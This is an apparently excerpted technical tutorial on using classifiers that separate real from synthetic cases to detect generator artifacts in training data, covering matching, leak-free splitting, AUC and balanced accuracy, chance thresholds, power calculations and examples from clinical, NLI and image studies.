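# Using classifiers that tell real from synthetic cases to find artifacts a trained model may exploit

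## What a real-versus-synthetic classifier tests

A real-versus-synthetic classifier is a model that learns to tell real cases from artificially generated ones. Developers who train other models on generated data use it to check that data. If the classifier can tell the two apart on cases outside its training set, the generated cases differ from the real ones, and the features it relies on suggest where they differ. The difference may or may not harm a model trained on the generated data.

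Such a check is needed where expert judgment is scarce, as it is for medication errors. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) cites an estimate of 237 million medication errors a year in England, 66 million of them potentially clinically significant. Documents with errors marked by an expert are much rarer. Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu (2024) released *MEDEC*, which they describe as the first public benchmark for finding and correcting errors in clinical notes. It contains 3,848 texts, 488 of them notes from three US hospital systems.

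A language model can fill the gap by writing cases to fit answers the developer has already chosen, so no expert has to label them afterwards. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys this practice in medicine and adds thirteen case studies. In one, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about 3,000 messages from patients recovering from a caesarean section, and the prompt specified how severe each complaint should be.

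The *generator* is the model or procedure that writes the synthetic cases. The *task model* trains on those cases to make the expert's judgment, such as whether a case contains an error, or whether it is urgent or routine. That judgment is the *answer*. The *source label* records only whether a case is real or synthetic, and a *discriminator* is a classifier that learns to predict the source label.

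### The worry about generated cases

An *artifact* is a pattern in the synthetic cases that comes from how the generator produced them and does not hold in real cases. A stock phrase, a typical length, or a narrow range of mistakes can be an artifact. Nothing in the training data distinguishes artifacts from medical patterns, so the task model may learn either.

Testing on more synthetic cases does not expose the problem, because the test cases carry the same artifacts. In the caesarean study, a classifier fine-tuned on the generated messages graded 97.5% of 750 held-out messages correctly. GPT-4o-mini, which had written them, graded 98% correctly without fine-tuning. Both models may have recognised clinical severity, or they may have recognised how GPT-4o-mini writes when the prompt asks for a severe case. The test cannot distinguish these explanations without real messages. Only one of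 Apartsin and Aperstein's thirteen studies reports a score on real patients' text. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on behavioural health notes, presents its scores on synthetic notes as a check that the workflow runs, not as estimates of clinical performance.

Two quantities measure the damage. The *transfer gap* is the task model's accuracy on held-out synthetic cases minus its accuracy on real cases. The *shortfall* is the accuracy of a model trained on real cases minus that of the model trained on synthetic cases, with both tested on the same real cases. In the notation of Apartsin and Aperstein, where S→R means "train on synthetic, test on real", the transfer gap is S→S minus S→R, and the shortfall is R→R minus S→R.

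The transfer gap and the shortfall can differ widely. Suppose a task model trained on synthetic cases scores 95% on synthetic cases and 80% on real ones, a transfer gap of 15 points. If a model trained on real cases scores only 82% on the same real test set, the shortfall is 2 points, and most of the gap probably reflects harder test cases. But where real cases are scarce, the model trained on them may be poor for lack of data, and a small shortfall is then weak evidence that the synthetic cases are good.

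*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) examines detectors trained on correct programs into which researchers have inserted bugs. Such detectors can exceed 90% accuracy on test programs made the same way, but fewer than 10% of their warnings are correct in real code repositories.

He and colleagues separated two causes of this drop using a detector for misused variables. When they replaced the inserted bugs in the test set with real ones, recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56% and precision (the share of warnings that are right) by 7%. They then added enough correct code to make bugs about as rare as they are in practice, and precision fell to 3%. Much of the drop in precision therefore came from the rarity of real bugs, which is not an artifact of how any single bug was written. The drop in recall is better evidence that the detector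 had learned what inserted bugs look like.

### A running example

In this invented example, a task model must spot medication errors in hospital discharge summaries. Its developers have 2,000 synthetic summaries and 400 real ones. The generator planted an error in half of the synthetic summaries, and half of the real ones also contain an error. The shares are equal to keep the rarity problem out of the example.

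Two features of the text matter. Mark A is a dose written out as "milligrams" instead of "mg". Mark B is a sentence saying that somebody checked the dose. A generator might overuse mark B because the prompt asks for a hidden error, and a reassuring remark helps to hide it.

| | 2,000 synthetic summaries | 400 real summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mark A, with an error | 80% | 20% |
| Mark A, without an error | 80% | 20% |
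| Mark B, with an error | 90% | 50% |
| Mark B, without an error | 10% | 50% |
| Mark B, all summaries | 50% | 50% |

How often mark A appears depends on the source but not on the answer. Mark B is equally common in both sources, but it is correlated with the answer only in the synthetic one.

### Scoring the discriminator

*Separability* is how well a discriminator tells the two sources apart on cases kept out of its training. Accuracy is a poor measure of it when the sources differ in size. With 2,000 synthetic and 400 real summaries, a discriminator that has learned nothing can reach 83% accuracy by labeling every summary synthetic.

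*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the discriminator's accuracy on synthetic cases and its accuracy on real cases. The discriminator that labels every case synthetic gets 100% on synthetic cases and 0% on real ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance level. A discriminator that labels 90% of the synthetic cases and 70% of the real ones correctly has a balanced accuracy of 80%.

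Most discriminators give each case a score, such as an estimated probability that it is synthetic. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold above which a case counts as synthetic. The *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of synthetic cases caught against the share of real cases wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn synthetic case scores higher than a randomly drawn real one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation.

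AUC and balanced accuracy can disagree. A discriminator might score every synthetic case between 0.4 and 0.5 and every real case below 0.4. Its AUC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it labels every case real, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The two measures are equal for a discriminator that outputs only a yes or a no.

In *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) score discriminators by held-out accuracy and AUC, and treat the result as one of several measures of data quality. They caution that a good result on one measure does not imply a good result on another. Generated cases can look realistic and still be bad training data.

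A *classifier two-sample test* uses the classifier's score to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes it in five steps: label the cases by source, shuffle and split them into a training set and a test set, train a classifier on the training set, measure its accuracy on the test set, and compute the probability of an accuracy at least that high if both sources had the same distribution. If they did, the classifier could only guess, and with equal numbers of cases from each source, its number of correct answers would behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

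Rejecting the hypothesis of identical sources shows little, since two groups of real cases seldom have identical distributions either. Developers can compare the result with a *real-versus-real baseline*, the score that a discriminator reaches on two groups of real cases, such as summaries from two hospitals. If the discriminator separates the two hospitals with an AUC of 0.80, an AUC of 0.82 between real and synthetic summaries is unremarkable. Developers can also test the method with a *planted control*. They add an artifact of known strength, such as a fixed phrase in 30% of the synthetic cases, and see whether the method finds it.

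### Origins

The method draws on domain adaptation, statistics and research on language datasets. Domain adaptation studies models that train on one kind of data and work on another. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) credits Ben-David and colleagues (2006, 2010) with the idea of measuring the distance between two kinds of data by how well a classifier separates them. This distance also appears in a bound on the model's error after transfer. In statistics, Lopez-Paz and Oquab credit Friedman (2003) with reducing the comparison of two samples to a classification problem. In research on language datasets, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examines a task in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true, possibly true or false.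 Crowd workers had written the hypotheses to fit a given answer, much as a generator does now. A simple classifier that never saw the premise still got 67% of the answers right in one dataset, SNLI, and about 53% in another, MultiNLI, compared with about a third for always giving the most common answer.

### Four conditions for harm

A feature of the synthetic cases harms the task model only if all of the following hold:

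1. The feature differs between synthetic and real cases, either in how often it occurs or in what it occurs together with.
2. It affects the answer that a model can learn from the synthetic data.
3. The task model learns it.
4. It misleads the task model on real cases.

A discriminator tests only the first condition. Even there it can miss a difference, and a high score leaves the other three conditions open.

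The features that most clearly affect what a model can learn are *answer-linked artifacts*, which predict the answer in the synthetic data but not in real cases. For example, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) recreated part of SNLI with three language models, using nearly the same instructions given to the crowd workers. Asked to contradict the premise that two women are hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the hypothesis that two women are swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, and 92% of the uses of "swimming" were in contradictions. Classifiers that read only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the three generated datasets, against 72% on the human-written one. A discriminator comparing GPT-4's sentences with human ones might well pick up the word "swimming",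 but it would not reveal that the word is linked to one answer.

Spreading a feature evenly over the answers removes the link between the two without removing the feature. Gururangan and colleagues suggest this kind of balancing, and point out that artifacts are a fault in the distribution and do not make any single example wrong. But balancing does not help with gaps in coverage. If a generator plants only tenfold overdoses, a model that looks only for those will do perfectly on the synthetic cases and miss most other errors in real ones.

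A task model does not necessarily use an available shortcut. To look for signs of shortcut use, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full models, which were also given the premise, scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap would be expected if the models used the give-away words, but the hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

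The remaining condition concerns real cases, and some regularities in synthetic cases also hold there. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiments, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on human-written sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences and 72% on human ones, so GPT-4's sentences evidently contain some of the same give-aways as people's. But classifiers trained on generated sentences did much worse on the human-written set than on sentences from other language models. An artifact is an *exploitable artifact* if the task model can use it to do well on synthetic cases while doing worse on real ones, and it causes harm when the model does use it.

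A drop in performance on real cases does not identify the feature that caused it. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on drug names that they had misspelled by randomly inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. Its AUC was 0.947 on held-out names with the same kind of misspellings and 0.786 on names from a nursing-home database that were absent from its training data. Real misspellings, such as "simethacone" for simethicone, may follow sound more than random edits do. But the nursing-home data also differed in the names it contained and in how staff recorded them, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to the random edits.

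## Assembling the cases and training the discriminator

A discriminator picks up any difference between the real and synthetic cases, whether it comes from the generator or from how developers collected the files. Most of the work therefore comes before training, when developers match the two sets, split them so that closely related cases stay together, and choose the discriminator's inputs. After training, they compare its score with chance and with a real-versus-real baseline, and they repeat the test whenever the generator or its prompt changes.

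### Matching the real and synthetic cases

A classifier can separate two sets of human writing by topic alone. Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied their test to papers from NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The test detected a difference in every run when it compared papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, but in only 0.2% of runs when both samples were Bayesian papers. If the real discharge summaries come from a cardiac ward and the synthetic ones cover a whole hospital, a discriminator may learn little more than to recognize cardiology terms.

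The mix of answers is easy to match, because the developers chose the answers of the synthetic cases. *Novel Knowledge-Guided Generative Methods for Synthetic Transcriptomic Data* (2026), which generates gene-activity data for subtypes of breast cancer, compares the real test set with an equal number of generated samples that have the same subtype labels. If the mix isn't matched, a discriminator that can recognise the answer can use it to help tell real cases from synthetic ones. For example, if half of the synthetic summaries contain a medication error and only 5% of the real ones do, the discriminator can identify many synthetic summaries by detecting errors.

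Some generators deliberately change how often different kinds of cases appear. In *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection*, Khanal and Narayan (2026) generate traces, which are records of the events in one run of a program, and oversample rare paths. In one example batch, the frequency of a retry step rose from 7% in the real logs to 11%. A discriminator that detects such a shift is detecting a choice the developers made. They can avoid this by drawing the synthetic cases for the test at the real rates.

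Length is harder to handle because the generator itself may cause the difference. Suppose the real summaries average 900 words and the synthetic ones 400. If the developers capped the output at 400 words, the gap doesn't reflect how the generator writes. If the generator stops early without a cap, short length is an artifact, and matching on length hides it. It therefore makes sense to run the discriminator before and after matching and keep both scores. To match, developers can pair each real summary with a synthetic one of similar length. Truncating the long summaries instead would leave broken-off endings in only one source.

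Differences in file format and time period raise similar problems. Real notes may contain placeholders where a hospital removed names, and real photographs may be compressed files while the generated images are not. Real summaries from 2018 cannot mention COVID-19, and a generator trained on recent data may mention drugs that were not yet on sale then. Developers can state a date in the prompt or use recent real cases.

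Both sources should also go through the same preprocessing as the task model's cases, because a difference that this preprocessing removes cannot reach the task model. In the running example, software that rewrites "milligrams" as "mg" would erase mark A from both sources. Without such software, mark A reaches the task model and should stay in the test.

The generator's training data affects how to interpret any gap between real and synthetic cases that remains after matching. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) studies image generators trained on the same real images as the classifiers, and therefore attributes any remaining gap to the generator. A language model that writes discharge summaries was trained on other text, so a gap may instead reflect the house style of one hospital, which the prompt never described.

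### Splitting without leaks

Random splitting is not enough when cases are related. All cases that share a patient, an author, a code repository, a seed case or a prompt template belong on the same side of the split. (A seed case is a real case that the generator rewrites or imitates.)

Related cases with the same source label raise the discriminator's score when they are split between the training and test sets. A discriminator trained on three summaries of one patient can recognise a fourth by its medical history and label it real without having learned how real summaries differ from synthetic ones. Synthetic cases generated from the same prompt template cause the same problem.

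Related cases with opposite labels lower the AUC when they are split between the training and test sets. Suppose the generator rewrote a real summary, and the original is in the training set and the rewritten version in the test set. The discriminator has learned to associate this medical history with the label "real", so it tends to misclassify the rewritten version. Enough such pairs can bring the AUC below 0.5. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of credit-default data, interprets values below 0.5 as a sign of duplicated real rows and ranks generators by how far the AUC is from 0.5 in either direction. Averaging AUCs over several datasets is therefore risky, because values of 0.45 and 0.55 average to 0.50, which looks perfect.

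Before splitting the data, developers can check for synthetic records that copy real ones. For each of n real records, *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) measures the distance to the nearest other real record and to the nearest of n − 1 synthetic records, so each real record has the same number of possible neighbours in both sets. If the nearest synthetic records are much closer than the nearest real ones, the generator has probably copied real records.

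The real cases should also be new to the generator. If they were in its training data or were examples in its prompt, it may repeat parts of them.

In the running example, the developers could put 200 real and 200 synthetic summaries in the test set, each from a different patient. That leaves 200 real and 1,800 synthetic summaries for training. Unless the developers give the two sources equal total weight, the discriminator will tend to label everything synthetic.

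### Choosing the input and the classifier

Raw text or images keep every difference available to the task model, including differences in formatting. Tabular features, such as length or the number of drug names, make the result easier to interpret but limit the test to features someone thought to list. Frozen embeddings, which are vectors from a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed, allow a simple classifier to work with a few hundred cases, but the pretrained model may have discarded the differences between real and synthetic cases.

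*Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* shows that real and generated images formed distinct groups in the features of a classifier trained to separate them, but overlapped considerably in those of an ordinary classifier trained to recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs). The choice of features matters because recognising objects does not require keeping traces of the generator.

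Embeddings can also reveal which cases are real if the pretrained model was trained on them. The model may represent those cases differently from any new case, and the discriminator may detect the difference. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) uses V-JEPA, a vision model from Meta, because its training data did not include ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A classifier using V-JEPA still separated real from synthetic images with very high confidence, though not perfectly. This precaution is harder to take with clinical text because few developers of language models publish a full list of their training data.

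Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a more flexible classifier can find more complicated differences but needs more training cases, which leaves fewer for the test. In their experiments, extra flexibility brought no significant improvement. With a few hundred real cases, logistic regression on word counts or frozen embeddings is a reasonable start, with a fine-tuned language model as a second attempt.

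Trying several classifiers guards against a poor choice. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, trained three kinds of neural network on handwritten digits and reported the best test accuracy. Reporting the best result does little harm with thousands of test images. With 400 test cases, three useless classifiers each have a 5% chance of passing a 5% significance threshold, and a 14% chance that at least one passes if their errors are independent. Developers can avoid this by choosing the classifier on cases set aside from the training set.

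A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a discriminator, which its generator learns to fool, but that discriminator is a poor substitute for a newly trained one. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), the GAN's discriminator was 59.5% accurate on 100 real and 100 synthetic images of skin cancer, while two dermatologists averaged 66.5%. It labeled most images synthetic, so its accuracy was 84% on the synthetic images and 35% on the real ones. The overall figure doesn't show this bias, which is a reason to report accuracy separately for real and synthetic images.

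### The score that chance produces

If the two sources have the same distribution, the discriminator classifies each test case correctly with probability 1/2. Scored as 1 if correct and 0 if not, each classification has a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The accuracy on n balanced test cases is the average of n such scores, so it has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n). For large n, its distribution is approximately normal.

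With 200 real and 200 synthetic test cases, n is 400, the variance is 1/1,600, and the standard error is its square root, 0.025. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, so the one-sided 5% threshold is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.025 = 0.541. To exceed it, the discriminator must classify at least 217 of the 400 cases correctly.

The AUC is a rescaled Mann-Whitney statistic, a standard measure of whether one group ranks above another, so it has its own chance distribution. With r real and s synthetic test cases and no ties, the variance of that distribution is (r + s + 1)/(12rs).

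| Test cases per source | Standard error of accuracy | 5% threshold for accuracy | Standard error of AUC | 5% threshold for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.582 | 0.058 | 0.595 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.541 | 0.029 | 0.548 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.518 | 0.013 | 0.521 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.508 | 0.006 | 0.509 |

With 5,000 cases per source, an accuracy of 0.51 is statistically significant but barely better than chance. A score below the threshold may only mean that the test had too little statistical power.

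The number of real test cases limits how much precision developers can gain by adding synthetic ones. With r real and s synthetic test cases, the variance of balanced accuracy under chance is at most (1/r + 1/s)/16. By this bound, the standard error is 0.025 with 200 of each and 0.019 with 200 real and 1,000 synthetic cases. With 200 real cases, it can't fall below 0.018 however many synthetic cases the developers add.

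These formulas assume independent test cases. Suppose the 200 real summaries come from only 50 patients, four from each, and the discriminator classifies each patient's four summaries the same way. The real half then provides only as much information as 50 independent cases. The standard error rises to 0.040 and the threshold to 0.565.

### Intervals, permutation tests and baselines

A confidence interval shows how large the separability might be, while a threshold shows only whether the score is compatible with chance. One way to get an interval is to bootstrap the test set by drawing patients at random with replacement, separately for each source, recomputing the AUC, and repeating this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting AUCs form the interval. For an AUC of 0.82 on 200 real and 200 synthetic cases, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.78 to 0.86.

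This interval treats the trained discriminator as fixed. A different split or random seed would produce a different discriminator, so developers should also repeat the training. *TabSCM* (2026), which generates tabular data, follows a common software package in averaging the AUC over repeated random splits. But because the splits reuse the same cases, the average can look very stable and still be wrong if the sample of real cases was small or unusual.

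The 1/(4n) formula also fails under cross-validation because cases are reused, with each one entering the test set in turn. A *permutation test* doesn't need the formula. Developers shuffle the source labels, rerun everything from tuning to scoring, and record the score. After 999 shuffles, they calculate the p-value by counting the shuffled scores at least as high as the score from the true labels, adding one, and dividing by 1,000. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* applies the same logic to its distances, taking the p-value from the rank of the observed result among the shuffled ones.

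When developers shuffle the labels, they have to give all summaries of one patient the same label. If each synthetic case has its own real seed case, they swap labels only within each pair. Retraining the discriminator 999 times can take a lot of compute. With a single held-out test set, developers can instead keep the trained discriminator and shuffle only the test labels.

One form of real-versus-real baseline compares random halves of the real cases. Since both halves have the same distribution, the score should be close to 0.5, and a clearly higher score suggests a leak or a programming error. Rafi and colleagues point out that classifiers have an advantage here because chance accuracy is 50% for any dataset, while the FID, a common distance between sets of images, gives a different value for random halves of different datasets.

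The other form compares natural groups, such as two hospitals or two years, to measure ordinary variation. The comparison is fair only if both discriminators have the same design and the same number of training and test cases, because a discriminator usually improves with more training data. If the 400 real summaries come equally from two hospitals, the developers can train on 100 from each hospital and test on the remaining 100 from each. They then rerun the real-versus-synthetic test with the same number of cases. With so few test cases, an AUC of 0.80 between the hospitals would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.86, so a small difference between the two scores may be due to chance.

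The choice of groups determines how demanding the baseline is. A classifier may be able to separate two hospitals with different record software almost perfectly, and nearly any generator would look good by comparison. Developers should choose groups on which they expect the task model to work equally well.

Developers can also set a pass mark in advance. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *ICare-DT*, set a maximum AUC of 0.75 before testing a generator that adds simulated treatment effects to real intensive-care records. The generator passed with 0.572. Setting the limit beforehand prevents developers from adjusting it to fit the result, but they still need to justify the number, which they can do with a real-versus-real baseline.

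### Repeating the test for each generator and prompt

A discriminator trained on one generator's output may fail on another's. *GenSyn10* (2026) trained several image classifiers to separate real photographs from the output of known generators. Their performance fell by 3.8 to 18.2 points on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which was absent from their training data, and several classified the new synthetic images as real. Developers therefore need to train a new discriminator each time they change generators. If they reuse the old one, its score may drop, and they may wrongly conclude that the new cases are more realistic.

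Pooling cases from several generators can hide that some generators' cases are much easier to tell from real ones than others'. If a discriminator's AUC is 0.95 on one generator's cases and 0.50 on another's, the pooled AUC with equal numbers from each is about 0.73. Pooling cases from different prompt versions can hide the same kind of difference, so developers should record which model, prompt and sampling settings produced each case.

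Real test cases become less reliable with repeated testing. If the developers revise the prompt twenty times and keep whichever version scores closest to 0.5 on the same 200 real summaries, that version's score will be too favourable. A separate set of real cases, used only once at the end, gives a fairer score. Khanal and Narayan write that the component that accepts or rejects synthetic batches checks only hard constraints, such as whether each step may follow the previous one, but their example report also lists a discriminator AUC of 0.503. If such a score influenced which batches passed, it could not also be an independent measure of their realism.

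### How studies from 2026 run the test

*Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2026) compares five generators of diagnosis codes, using hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. It splits the data by patient and scores each generator as 1 − 2 × |0.5 − accuracy|, where 1 means the discriminator does no better than chance. Three of the generators preserve the order of visits. The best of these, a small version of the language model GPT-2, scored 0.355, which corresponds to a discriminator accuracy of 82%. The other two, CorGAN and MedGAN, produce a single list of codes per patient and scored 0.131 and 0.056, or 93% and 97% accuracy.

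Jiang and colleagues conclude that the generators that preserve order are more realistic. But they tested those generators with an LSTM, a network that reads visits in sequence, and the other two, CorGAN and MedGAN, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and reads the codes as one list. CorGAN and MedGAN may have seemed less realistic only because the random forest was the better discriminator. Using an LSTM for all five would also have been unfair, because CorGAN and MedGAN put all of a patient's codes into one visit, and the LSTM could have identified their output as synthetic from the number of visits alone. A fairer comparison would convert the output of all five generators to one list per patient and test each with the random forest.

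It is also uncertain whether the accuracy was high because CorGAN and MedGAN miss correlations between codes, as Jiang and colleagues propose. MedGAN closely reproduced the real pattern of pairs among the 50 most common codes. But its 10,000 synthetic patients contained only 2,429 of the 6,955 codes in the vocabulary, so the random forest may have relied on the absence of rare diagnoses.

In *Sequential versus fully conditional specification for tree-based synthesis of health data*, Chapelle and Sedki (2026) built an AUC-based two-sample metric for small medical datasets. They draw a sample with replacement from the real rows, merge it with an equal number of synthetic rows, train a decision tree on 80% of the merged rows, and compute the AUC on the rest. They report 1 minus the AUC, averaged over 100 synthetic datasets for each setting.

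Because real rows are drawn with replacement, about 55% of those in the test set will also appear in the training set. This suits Chapelle and Sedki's purpose, which is to measure closeness to the particular dataset that researchers collected. In a search for artifacts, the repeated rows are a flaw, because the discriminator can raise its score by recognising them. Chapelle and Sedki's smallest dataset has 97 rows, which leaves about 39 in each test set, so the standard error of a single AUC is 0.09 if the discriminator is only guessing. Averaging over 100 runs gives a much steadier figure, but all the runs depend on the same 97 patients.

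For event traces, Khanal and Narayan classify whole traces with a simple model, such as logistic regression or a small neural network, and report a cross-validated AUC. Keeping traces whole prevents events from one run of a program from appearing in both the training and test data. The average AUC was 0.503 for their own generator, 0.524 for the strongest competitor, and 0.742 for the condition with no synthetic data. They do not explain what the classifier compared in that last condition, so the figure cannot serve as a baseline. If it compared real traces with other real traces, a random split should have given an AUC near 0.5, and 0.742 would mean that the two groups differed in some other way.

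| Study | Unit | Discriminator | Reported score | Value for no separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | All codes of one patient | LSTM or random forest | 1 − 2 × \|0.5 − accuracy\| | 1 |
| Chapelle and Sedki | One row of a table | Decision tree | 1 − AUC | 0.5 |
| Khanal and Narayan | One whole trace | Logistic regression or small network | AUC | 0.5 |
| *TabSCM* | One row of a table | Classifier retrained on several splits | 2 − 2 × AUC | 1 |

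An AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.20 on Chapelle and Sedki's scale and 0.40 on the *TabSCM* scale, so anyone comparing studies should first convert the scores back to accuracy or AUC.

### When formatting produces a near-perfect score

A discriminator can score highly even when no generator is involved. Rafi and colleagues made barely visible changes to copies of real handwritten-digit images, for instance by blurring them slightly, adding faint noise, or reducing 256 grey levels to 64. A neural network told the originals from the altered copies with more than 90% accuracy for each type of change. If developers save real and synthetic images with different software, a discriminator could score this highly even if the generator were perfect.

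In medical records, the pattern of measurement can have the same effect. In 400 intensive-care stays that Li and colleagues examined, the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in only 4%. They note that an earlier benchmark records a simulated outcome every hour. A discriminator could recognise such records by their lack of gaps, without using any physiological information. Li and colleagues' own generator passed their test once it reproduced how staff record values.

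Text contains many such clues. Suppose that in the running example 98% of the real summaries contain a placeholder such as "[NAME]", and none of the synthetic ones do. The rule "a placeholder means real" correctly classifies 98% of the real summaries and 100% of the synthetic ones, for a balanced accuracy of 99%. But it does not show how the generator writes about medication.

Developers can find this out with a few extra runs:

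1. Train a discriminator on formatting alone. Its input could be the file size, the number of line breaks and the punctuation, or the text with every word replaced by the same symbol. A high score shows that formatting is enough to separate the sources. It does not show that they are otherwise alike.
2. Convert both sources to one format, for example by giving the synthetic summaries the same placeholders, and train a new discriminator on the result.
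3. Send half of the real cases through the software that prepares the synthetic ones, and test the two halves against each other. A score well above 0.5 means that the software leaves a trace.

Retraining in the second run is essential, since an old discriminator may fail on converted cases just because they look unfamiliar, even if plenty of differences remain. Rafi and colleagues therefore trained new networks for every version of their images. On unaltered digits, their networks easily separated real from generated images. The best network still reached 80% accuracy after heavy blurring and about two-thirds after the images were shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, so fine-grained traces of the generator could not explain all of the separation. With photographs of faces, accuracy came close to 50% only at 4 × 4 pixels, when the face was no longer visible. A fall to chance after such drastic treatment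 does not show that formatting was responsible, since the treatment also removed the content.

In the running example, suppose adding placeholders to the synthetic summaries lowers the balanced accuracy from 99% to 80%. Mark A alone could account for that 80%, because the spelling "milligrams" occurs in 80% of synthetic and 20% of real summaries. Finding mark B requires further tests, such as training one discriminator on the cases with an error and another on the cases without one.

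## When failure to separate the sources proves nothing

A score near chance is a *null result*, meaning the discriminator found no evidence that the real and synthetic cases differ. A difference may still exist, but there may be too few cases to reveal it, the discriminator may be unable to compute it, or the input may no longer contain it. A task model trained on the same synthetic cases may have none of these limitations, and it can then learn an artifact that the discriminator missed.

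### Too few cases

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. A discriminator's power depends on the number of test cases and on its true accuracy, meaning the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of new cases. With 200 real and 200 synthetic test cases, the 5% threshold is an accuracy of 0.541, so the power is the probability that the observed accuracy exceeds that threshold.

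Write the true accuracy as 1/2 + ε and the total number of test cases as n. The observed accuracy then has a mean of 1/2 + ε and a standard error of √((1/4 − ε²)/n). From this, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula, which for a 5% threshold becomes

power = Φ((ε√n − 0.822) / √(1/4 − ε²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and 0.822 is half of 1.645. For a true accuracy of 0.55 and 400 test cases, the numerator is 0.05 × 20 − 0.822 = 0.178 and the denominator is 0.497. Their ratio is 0.36, so the power is Φ(0.36), or 64%. For a true accuracy of 0.52, the ratio is −0.85 and the power is 20%, so four out of five such tests would miss the difference.

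| Test cases per source | Power at true accuracy 0.52 | At 0.55 | At 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 26% | 64% |
| 200 | 20% | 64% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 56% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the sources, developers need about 310 test cases per source if the classifier's true accuracy is 0.55, and about 1,930 if it is 0.52.

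A discriminator's true accuracy can be as low as 55% even when a few cases contain a strong artifact. Suppose a stock phrase occurs in 10% of the synthetic summaries and in none of the real ones. A discriminator that relies on this phrase alone correctly classifies 10% of the synthetic summaries and all of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. If the phrase always accompanies an error, the task model can learn to flag every summary that contains it.

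A shortage of training cases lowers a classifier's true accuracy. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports training classifiers to recognise images generated by diffusion models. In one experiment, the classifiers had to assign each image to one of four sources: a collection of photographs or one of three image generators. Doubling the training set from 5,000 to 10,000 images per source raised the accuracy of the image network ResNet-50 from 88% to 93%. Two other networks improved from 76% to 84% and from 81% to 85%. If 5,000 images per source were too few to show the full difference between the sources, the 200 real training summaries in the running example may be too few as well.

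### A classifier that cannot compute the difference

More cases do not help if the test measures something that is the same in both sources. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared samples from a normal distribution with samples from Student's t-distribution, which has a different shape, after giving both the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one sample tends to rank above the other, did worst of all the methods because the average ranks coincide. Their small neural network was among the best.

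Mark B, the sentence saying that somebody checked the dose, causes a similar problem in the running example. Suppose preprocessing has removed mark A, so mark B is the only difference left. Half of the summaries in each source contain mark B, and half contain an error. A logistic regression with one input for mark B and one for the error would give both a weight of about zero, because each is equally common in the two sources.

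The sources differ only in how mark B and the error are combined. Both are present or both absent in 90% of the synthetic summaries, compared with 50% of the real ones. A classifier that labels these summaries synthetic and the rest real gets 90% of the synthetic summaries and 50% of the real ones right, a balanced accuracy of 70%. But it must be able to recognise an error, and a classifier that only counts words can't tell that a dose is wrong.

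A network's prior training can matter more than its design. You et al. trained three kinds of network to separate the small photographs in CIFAR-10 from images generated by two diffusion models, U-ViT and EDM, using 50,000 training images from each source. Some networks started from random weights, and others had already learned to classify the larger photographs in ImageNet.

| Network | U-ViT, random start | U-ViT, pretrained | EDM, random start | EDM, pretrained |
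|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.70% | 99.92% | 56.13% | 96.25% |
| ViT-S | 52.66% | 98.04% | 55.32% | 89.38% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 56.37% | 99.96% | 53.27% | 98.43% |

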